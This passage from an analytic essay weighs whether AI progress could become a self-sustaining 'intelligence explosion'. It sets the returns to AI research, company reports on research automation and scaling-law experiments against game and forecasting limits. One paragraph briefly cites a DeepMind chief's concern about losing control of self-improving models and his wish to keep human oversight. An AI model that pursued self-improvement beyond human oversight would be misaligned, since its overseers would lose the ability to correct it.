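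But r can be above 1 even when β is above 0. Over about 43 years, chip density doubled some 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so the return to research was around 5. With λ = 1, β is 0.2 and r is 1.8. If AI systems running on those chips could do all the research and the trend held, the equation would predict explosive growth, though the time needed to build chip factories would slow it. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 when λ is 1, which makes r equal to −1. Their work therefore supports the sceptics in most fields, but not in chips, which AI runs on.

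For AI algorithms the answer is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year, since the leading companies' staff has grown two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Genewein and colleagues use 3 in their own calculation and cite a newer estimate of about 6. With λ = 1, these figures imply:

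| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research, λ/β | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | −0.7 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the middle estimate is exactly 1. The calculation also assumes steady growth, which may have ended. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, efficiency must also improve faster to give the same return.

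The tenfold yearly growth of effective compute doesn't settle the question either, because much of it comes from better hardware and higher spending, which have so far grown without much help from AI researchers.

### What the companies report

Ord's exponent applies to research done without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, gives an idea of how far away such research is. The company estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that would take four to eight. In one breakdown by task, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

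Part of the improvement may not come from better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Most of the ideas still come from people. Researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of those who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

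AI agents' activity has grown much faster than results. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same report, says that agents' working time rose about elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is perhaps 17 per cent faster, though the two rates cover different models and dates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress.

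The gap has ordinary explanations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back, and so could tasks that resist automation as they take up more of researchers' work.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. That would be a large effect for such a new tool, but well short of replacing the researchers.

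Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, when it released its assessment of its model Gemini 4 Argon, that it had seen no significant end-to-end speed-up in AI research. This finding drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but that about 88 per cent of changes still needed work by a person. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase in pace was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

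Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. He told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the faster development and performance gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu wanted to keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control. Google released several models in the weeks around the two statements, so he may have seen evidence that the October report lacked. But neither account quantifies the effect, and the October index is the better evidence until Google publishes a newer one.

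The clearest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much the company's own models speed up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (the range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup. The estimate includes unreleased models. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

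Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining loop as growth that would keep speeding up with no further increase in staff or computing power. A doubled pace doesn't meet that definition, and AI companies are still adding plenty of staff and computing power.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going. He argues that returns are diminishing sharply behind the impressive AI numbers, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In his view, better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down.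 Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues similarly that more agents and computing power also bring more friction and repetition. It cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

A chart of Epoch index points against computing power can't show that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, because the index behaves like the logarithm of the odds of success. The chart does show how much computing power the next point will require.

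This objection applies less to Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, that strength is the product of three numbers: the return to research, the extra research effort that a gain in capability brings, and the gain in capability that better algorithms bring. If we stretch the capability scale so that better algorithms bring twice as many points, each point brings half as much research effort, and the product stays the same.

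The data are the weak part. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return to research of 1 and find that the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the Epoch index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them about four times as productive. That works out at 9 per cent a point and a loop strength of about 0.56, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would mean 2 to 4 per cent a point and a loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak to sustain itself, which is close to Naam's range.

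The result also changes if the return to research is not 1. The lowest return in the table above, combined with the lowest productivity gain, gives a strength of 0.05, while the highest figures give 1.2, which is over the threshold. The measurements therefore don't exclude a loop that is already above the threshold, though Naam may well be right about the period he looked at. The contribution of each extra point also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and METR's finding about Anthropic came out after Naam wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration.

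As Ord emphasises, whether growth explodes depends on f(A) at every future level of A, so a precise value for today wouldn't settle the question. Returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. He regards measured returns as limited evidence and suggests that companies also report their generation times.

### An explosion of efficiency

In most of these models, efficiency is what explodes. If A rises a thousandfold, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI researcher, but the copies need not be more intelligent than the original. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but he says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

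Efficiency could go to infinity without producing superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. On other tasks, Ord thinks performance may level off however much computing power is available. Cunningham and colleagues similarly separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the broad ones, for instance if AI became very good at optimising code but lacked the data to learn other practical skills.

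Greater efficiency raises capability when developers use the savings to train larger models. But under Ho and colleagues' formula, even a thousandfold efficiency gain raises capability by little more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

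## Training experiments on how performance changes with computing power

Most of the measurements so far come from models that companies built for their own purposes. In a training experiment, researchers choose a model's size, data and computing power themselves, vary them step by step and record the results. These experiments have produced unusually exact formulas, some of which include a number for the level at which improvement stops.

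### Power laws in pretraining

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They measure its performance by the *loss*. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95.

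Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. The loss fell as a power of each resource, provided that the other resources were plentiful. For computing power C, with a constant C₀, they found

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

The exponent is 0.076 for the number of parameters and 0.095 for the amount of data. On a power law, every tenfold increase reduces the loss by a fixed percentage, which is 11 per cent for computing power, 16 per cent for parameters and 20 per cent for data. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's proportions, such as its depth and width, made little difference.

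Kaplan and colleagues knew that their power law had to fail at some point, because it predicts that the loss falls towards zero, and text is never fully predictable. They also found that their formulas contradicted each other. They recommended using most of any extra computing power for larger models and little for more data, so the loss predicted from computing power would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with so little data. The two curves cross at a loss of about 1.7 and about 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that models would by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

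The crossing point depends on how computing power is divided between parameters and data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which means that data grows as the square root of computing power (C). With that growth rate, the 2020 formulas give a data-limited loss that falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the C^(−0.050) predicted from computing power, so the contradiction nearly disappears. DeepMind used this rule to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens of data. That took two-thirds of the computing power at the supposed crossing point, and the largest training runs have long since passed it.

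### What irreducible loss means

The Chinchilla formula, as researchers often call it, adds a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph and found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

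L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Computing power is roughly 6 × N × D, so a tenfold increase pays for 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as much data. Starting from Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives:

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
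| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase in computing power reduces the total loss by only 2.7 per cent, but it reduces the part above the floor by a third. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what remains above the floor.

Researchers who had only small models could not easily have detected the floor. For a model trained with a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power, the same formula predicts that a tenfold increase in computing power removes 10.4 per cent of the loss, close to the 11 per cent predicted by the 2020 power law, which has no floor.

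Loss has a floor because some outcomes can't be predicted with certainty. The best possible predictor of a fair coin gives each side a probability of one half, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per toss. Text is also partly unpredictable: many words can follow "My favourite city is", and even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over them.

Estimates of the floor vary. DeepMind's original fit gave 1.69 and the corrected one 1.82, which cut Chinchilla's estimated distance to the floor by almost a third, from 0.227 to 0.157. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same kind of formula to results on another collection of web text and got 1.87. The estimated floor may also include errors that a different kind of model could avoid, because the fit only reflects what the tested models seem unable to learn.

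### Why the floor is not a ceiling on intelligence

Even an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could not predict the random part of text, so its loss would also stop at a floor. Reaching that floor would require extraordinary abilities. If a web page printed a 300-digit number followed by its prime factors, the predictor would have to work out the factors, because the number completely determines them. It would also have to work out the last line of a difficult proof. The floor measures how unpredictable the text is, and a model very close to it could be far more capable than the people who wrote the text.

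Averaging the loss over all tokens also hides progress on the tokens that matter most. If one token in a thousand requires a hard step of reasoning, and a better model raises its probability of getting such tokens right from 10 to 90 per cent, the average loss falls by (ln 9)/1,000, or about 0.0022, which is roughly a tenth of one per cent of Chinchilla's loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide changes in ability that look qualitative, just as smooth economic growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

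Small gains in accuracy per step also add up over long tasks. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs them. It then has a 50 per cent chance of correctly finishing a task of ln 0.5/ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. If a method could never get below one error in a thousand steps, its longest feasible task would level off at about 700 steps, unless the system learned to catch its own mistakes. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice one mistake can cause others.

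In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well loss predicts performance on tasks. They pretrained small language models on the written moves of human chess games, then trained them further on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better on the puzzles after this further training, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. The same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion parameters, which they stopped at different points in its pretraining on mathematical text. However, the relation was curved, applied to one kind of test, and was weaker before the further training. There is no general formula for converting loss into practical abilities, such as running a laboratory.

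Forecasters who convert loss into test scores usually assume a ceiling, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a sigmoid to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, and finds that they level off near 95 per cent. Large models gain only one or two points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

### Why losses follow power laws

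Kaplan and colleagues admitted they had no solid theoretical understanding of their formulas. They noted that in simpler statistical models the exponent is very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. Later theorists developed this into an explanation based on the dimension of the data.

Suppose a network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and uses a simple rule in each. If the inputs vary in d independent directions, halving the width of every region multiplies the number of regions by 2^d, which is 4 for d = 2 and 1,024 for d = 10. With N regions, the width is therefore proportional to N^(−1/d). If each rule approximates a smooth curve with a straight line, its error grows with the square of the width. A loss that depends on the squared error grows with the fourth power of the width, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

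This explains why a power law appears and why its exponent is small for complicated data. But the exponent of 0.076 in the 2020 formula implies that text has about 53 dimensions, while the 0.348 in the corrected Chinchilla formula implies 11 or 12. The estimated number of dimensions depends on whether the fitted formula includes a floor.

In another account, which Michaud and others developed and Besiroglu and colleagues cite, prediction consists of many separate skills, some needed constantly and others hardly ever. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and models learn the common skills first, then a model that knows the n most common skills fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above the floor is a power law in the size of the model. With α =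 0.348, learning ten times as many skills removes 55 per cent of the loss above the floor. A model can also acquire a skill abruptly while its average loss barely changes, which fits the warning about hidden changes in ability.

To forecast with either account, researchers must first measure the dimension of the data or the frequencies of the skills, but in practice they usually infer these from the exponent they wanted to explain. The accounts also don't predict which ability will come next or how valuable it will be. A skill's frequency in text is a poor guide to its value, since proofs of new theorems are valuable but rare in any collection of documents. The accounts don't imply a ceiling on ability either. If the list of skills has no end, a larger model always has more to learn, though the new skills are needed less and less often. Both accounts assume that a model learns from a fixed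 body of data, whereas models now also learn from their own attempts at problems.

### Laws that bend, and data that fit several laws

Genewein and colleagues regard scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but they also cite examples from Caballero and others in which simple laws break down. One way to write a power law with a single break is

L = E + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

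Here x is the resource, b is a constant, d is the point where the law bends and f sets how gradual the bend is. Well below d, the last bracket is almost 1 and the exponent is c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. With c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.2, a tenfold increase in x removes 21 per cent of the loss above the floor before the bend and 50 per cent after it. If c₁ is −0.1 instead, progress stops after the bend. Measurements taken well below d are the same in both cases, so nobody can use them to predict whether progress will speed up or stop.

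Even when a curve has no break, extrapolating it is less certain than it looks. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and looked for versions of the Chinchilla formula that fitted them at least as well as the version produced by the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run, the extreme versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But on an artificial data set, two formulas within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated in computing power.

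The disagreement affects predicted dates less than its size suggests. If the computing power used in training runs grows fourfold a year, a factor of 14 amounts to about two years and a factor of 146 to about three and a half. The disagreement matters more for estimates of the height of a floor or ceiling, because waiting longer doesn't correct an estimate based on the wrong formula.

### Reinforcement learning and its sigmoid

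After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. DeepSeek used 100,000 hours of processor time (GPU-hours) for this stage of R1-Zero's training, only 3.75 per cent of the computing power used for pretraining. The leading companies have since increased the amount steeply.

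Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how performance changes with the computing power used in this stage. Most of their runs trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, gave the model 16 attempts at each one after every 100 training steps, and recorded the pass rate R. They fitted the results with

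R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. R plotted against the logarithm of computing power is a logistic curve.

In the standard recipe, called ScaleRL, the midpoint C_mid is 2,542 GPU-hours, B is 1.92 and A is 0.61. Training with ten times the midpoint's computing power therefore achieves 98.8 per cent of the possible gain, leaving only 1.2 per cent for any further training. Pretraining approaches its limit much more slowly, since a tenfold increase in computing power still leaves two-thirds of the distance to the floor.

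The ceiling moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the recipe or the model:

| Run | GPU-hours to half the gain | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer reasoning (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 attempts per training step instead of 768) | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested an error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceiling. Longer reasoning and larger batches slowed training at first but led to higher final performance, so anyone comparing the recipes after a short run would have picked the wrong one. The larger model exceeded the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the computing power.

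Some of the other changes that raised the ceiling had little to do with intelligence in the ordinary sense. In an early test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because rounding differences between the program that generated answers and the one that trained the model on them had been corrupting the training. A different training objective also raised it. Changing how errors were averaged over attempts or how rewards were scaled mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

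But the choices that affect the ceiling can't be cleanly separated from those that affect speed. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, even when they removed the extra precision. The remaining components apparently compensate for the missing one. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision among the choices that mainly affect speed, and the quality of the data and of the program that checks answers among those that can change the ceiling.

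### How far the fitted ceilings can be trusted

In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The new results closely followed the prediction, with a ceiling of 0.645. This is good evidence that the recipe was stable, but it is a weaker test of the formula because there was little left to predict. According to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93 per cent of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 per cent at 100,000.

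The estimated ceiling also depended on the type of curve. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. When the first 5,000 GPU-hours were left out of the fit, it gave 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The run leveled off near that value, so the sigmoid was clearly the better choice for this run.

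A later experiment was less favourable to the sigmoid. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted each run with a sigmoid and with a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of computing power. Over the first 200 training steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Which one fitted better became clear only when they extended both runs to nearly twice the computing power. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems levelled off like a sigmoid.

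Cheng and colleagues also proved a result that explains why this can happen. In their model of training, an AI has a fixed library of strategies, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use those that work. Under simplifying assumptions, both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate this process over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range. We should therefore expect either curve to fit closely over a short range, whether or not a ceiling is near.

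Shen and colleagues had the same problem in their chess experiments. Most of their runs ended too early to identify a ceiling, so they fitted straight lines. They had enough data to fit a sigmoid only for a model with 20 million parameters, and its ceiling was higher when pretraining had reached a lower loss. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the sigmoid to a system that proves theorems and practises on problems it generates. It reports that the estimated ceiling changes by only 1.1 per cent when half the data points are dropped at random, but it uses the estimate only to supplement long runs, since nobody can observe the true ceiling.

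Measuring performance on a different scale can remove the ceiling here, too. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning outside language models, describes an agent's "intrinsic performance", the least computing power needed to train an equally good agent. As long as the best agent for a larger computing budget is even slightly better than the best for a smaller one, intrinsic performance rises in proportion to the budget.

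### Ceilings that belong to a method

If reinforcement learning only made a model choose better among strategies it already had, pretraining would set its ceiling. The evidence for this is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, a model often solved more problems on its first try but fewer within 1,024 tries than before, as if the training had discarded some rare but useful strategies. On one planning task, however, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first try and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 tries.

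The trained model used an average of 2.66 reasoning approaches per question, down from 3.24 in the original model, but 12.7 per cent of its answers took an approach that had not appeared in 16 answers from the original. Sixteen answers are too few to show that an approach is new, because one that the original model used 2 per cent of the time would have a 72 per cent chance of not appearing among them. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning led the model to prefer correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but on hard puzzles it also made some wrong moves more likely.

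Whichever explanation is right, the ceilings in these experiments belong to the plateau regime. Each formula describes one training method with a given kind of model and data, and researchers have raised the level at which progress stops by using a larger model, allowing longer reasoning, training in larger batches or repairing a numerical fault. A bound would have to hold under every such change. The sigmoids also don't show how high the next method's ceiling will be or how long that method will take to find, so a developer who has reached 98 per cent of the gain possible on one curve may be close to a long plateau or a few weeks from a better method.

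## What extra ability buys in games, forecasting and practical work

The ceilings in training experiments are limits of particular methods. In a few fields, researchers know or can estimate the best result any method could achieve, so we can ask how far below it people are.

Results can level off for different reasons. *Saturation of ability* means players or programs stop getting better. *Saturation of the score* means they keep getting better but the measure can no longer show it, as when a whole class gets full marks. *Saturation of usefulness* means ability keeps rising but brings little extra benefit, because something else is in short supply. All three look like a flat line on a graph, but only saturation of ability would be evidence of a ceiling on intelligence.

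### How far champions are from perfect play

In tic-tac-toe, Hutter's example of a world with a low ceiling, most adults play perfectly. Checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, as Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved in 2007. The strongest human player, Marion Tinsley, came close to perfect play. He lost only seven games in a 45-year career, and when he played Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. Chinook wasn't yet perfect, so the draws don't prove that Tinsley was, but more ability would have gained him little.

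Nobody has solved chess, but computers have worked out the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. In *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the developers of the chess engine Stockfish, adding tables of these positions with up to six pieces raised the ratings of older versions by about 15 Elo points, but raised Stockfish 15's by only 2.7. Even in games that last seconds, Stockfish 15 scores almost as well without the tables as it would with perfect endgame knowledge.

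The University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) estimate the rating of a player who plays the whole game of chess perfectly. Suppose Stockfish 17 could score at least 25 per cent against any opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. A 25 per cent score means odds of 3 to 1 against, or a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3 = 191 Elo points. A perfect player would then rate at most about 200 points above Stockfish 17, in the 3,800s. The notes give 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range.

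The 25 per cent is an assumption, and other methods in the same notes give very different answers. Extrapolating from players' average errors to the rating at which errors would disappear gives 3,193 for one set of games. Estimating the rating at which a player would always choose the engine's preferred move gives more than 5,000.

If a perfect chess player's rating would be between 3,500 and 4,000, that is about 600 to 1,100 points above the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. At his peak, Carlsen would score about 3 points in 100 games against a perfect player rated 3,500, and 1 or 2 points in 1,000 games against one rated 4,000. These figures are rough because human and engine ratings come from separate pools of players. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the engine's lead over people is now almost impossible to measure, because a person would have to keep playing until they had at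 least a few draws and wins.

In Go, the gap is probably larger. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,135 and the human champion, Shin Jinseo, 3,800. Those ratings imply odds of about 2,200 to 1 in the program's favour, and nobody knows how much stronger a perfect player would be. Across these four games, people seem to be further from perfect play in the more complex ones.

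### How draws hide progress in chess

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Howey argues that chess engines quickly passed humans and then slowed near a limit, at a rating somewhere above 3,500. Howey argues that AI in general may level off in the same way, at some multiple of human ability.

Much of the slowdown comes from draws. Stockfish's FAQ reports that strong engines draw almost every game against one another from balanced openings. A match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory, yet the winner scores only 58.5 per cent, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Uski's *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* reports 100-game matches between two versions of Stockfish, in which 98 per cent of games were drawn with about a minute per player and 100 per cent with two minutes. These draws don't prove Uski's claim that chess is solved, because two similar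 programs could also draw by missing the same winning moves.

Testers can avoid most draws by starting from positions that favour one side and letting each engine play both sides. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 in both kinds of game:

| | About 10 seconds per player | About 60 seconds per player |
|---|---|---|
| Elo lead, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo lead, unbalanced openings | 165 | 164 |
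| Extra time the older version needs to catch up | About 6 times | About 16 times |

As games get longer, a newer version of Stockfish's lead over an older one shrinks, stays the same or grows, depending on the measure. The shrinking lead in balanced games is therefore due to saturation of the score. From unbalanced openings, Stockfish gained 628 points between versions 7 and 15. The last upgrade, from version 14 to 15, added 74 points. That was a larger gain than in four of the seven earlier upgrades, so progress had not levelled off by version 15.

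Extra thinking time brings diminishing returns in Elo. Eight times as much time was worth about 393 points in ten-second games and 218 in one-minute games, or 131 and 73 per doubling. *Doubling of time control*, a 2016 forum thread, fitted an S-shaped curve to such gains for another engine, Komodo, and predicted that further doublings would stop adding points at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, because every game would end in a draw.

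### Jones's experiment with Hex

Hex avoids the problem of draws because every game has a winner. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The models varied in network size and length of training. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them using about 700 million games. MoHex, a separate program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so its rating marked the top of the scale.

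On every board, the models at first played no better than random. The best rating for a given amount of computing power then rose in a nearly straight line, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, until it reached perfect play. The position of that ceiling can't be worked out from the straight part of the line, and Jones knew it only because MoHex had already reached it.

In the straight part of the curve, a player with twice the computing power of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games. The odds are the same in a simpler game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Jones suggests that more computing power may give a player a larger pool of strategies to choose from, but says the match could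 be a coincidence.

Every Hex board has a ceiling, which is perfect play, but the computing power needed to reach it grows exponentially with the size of the board. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the computing power needed by seven and widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo points. Results from small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones. Perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours of training on a single graphics card. If the pattern held up to 19×19, the size of a Go board, the same card would need about 97,000 years.

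Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, later found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that, because Elo is a logarithmic scale, such a straight line means that playing strength grows as a power of computing power. Go programs since 1990 have gained an estimated 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, about half the figure for Hex. That estimate is less reliable, since computing power explains only 49 per cent of the variation in the programs' performance.

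Neumann and Gros also found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero played well below the level their formula predicts for the best use of the same computing power. If the formula applies to Go, which is uncertain, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same training time. If so, both programs would have improved very little late in training because their networks were too small, not because they had reached the limit of how well Go can be played.

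### The limit that chance sets on forecasting

Unlike chess, Go and Hex, forecasting involves luck, so even a perfect forecaster would often seem to be wrong. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything that anyone could know beforehand. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible. A forecast of 60 per cent gets 0.22 and one of 50 per cent gets 0.25. On such a question, a perfect forecast therefore beats a coin-flip guess by only 0.04 on average.

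More information can lower this floor. Suppose a forecaster finds a document that sorts such events into two groups. Two-thirds of the events have a 95 per cent chance of happening, and the rest have a 20 per cent chance. The best expected score then falls from 0.21 to about 0.085. A machine might therefore beat a human who reasons perfectly from less information, because it can read more than any person could.

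Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so we can't calculate the floor for a real set of questions. We can only compare forecasters with one another, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. There is evidence that the limit is above ordinary human skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting contests, judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

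### A shared ceiling or a crossing?

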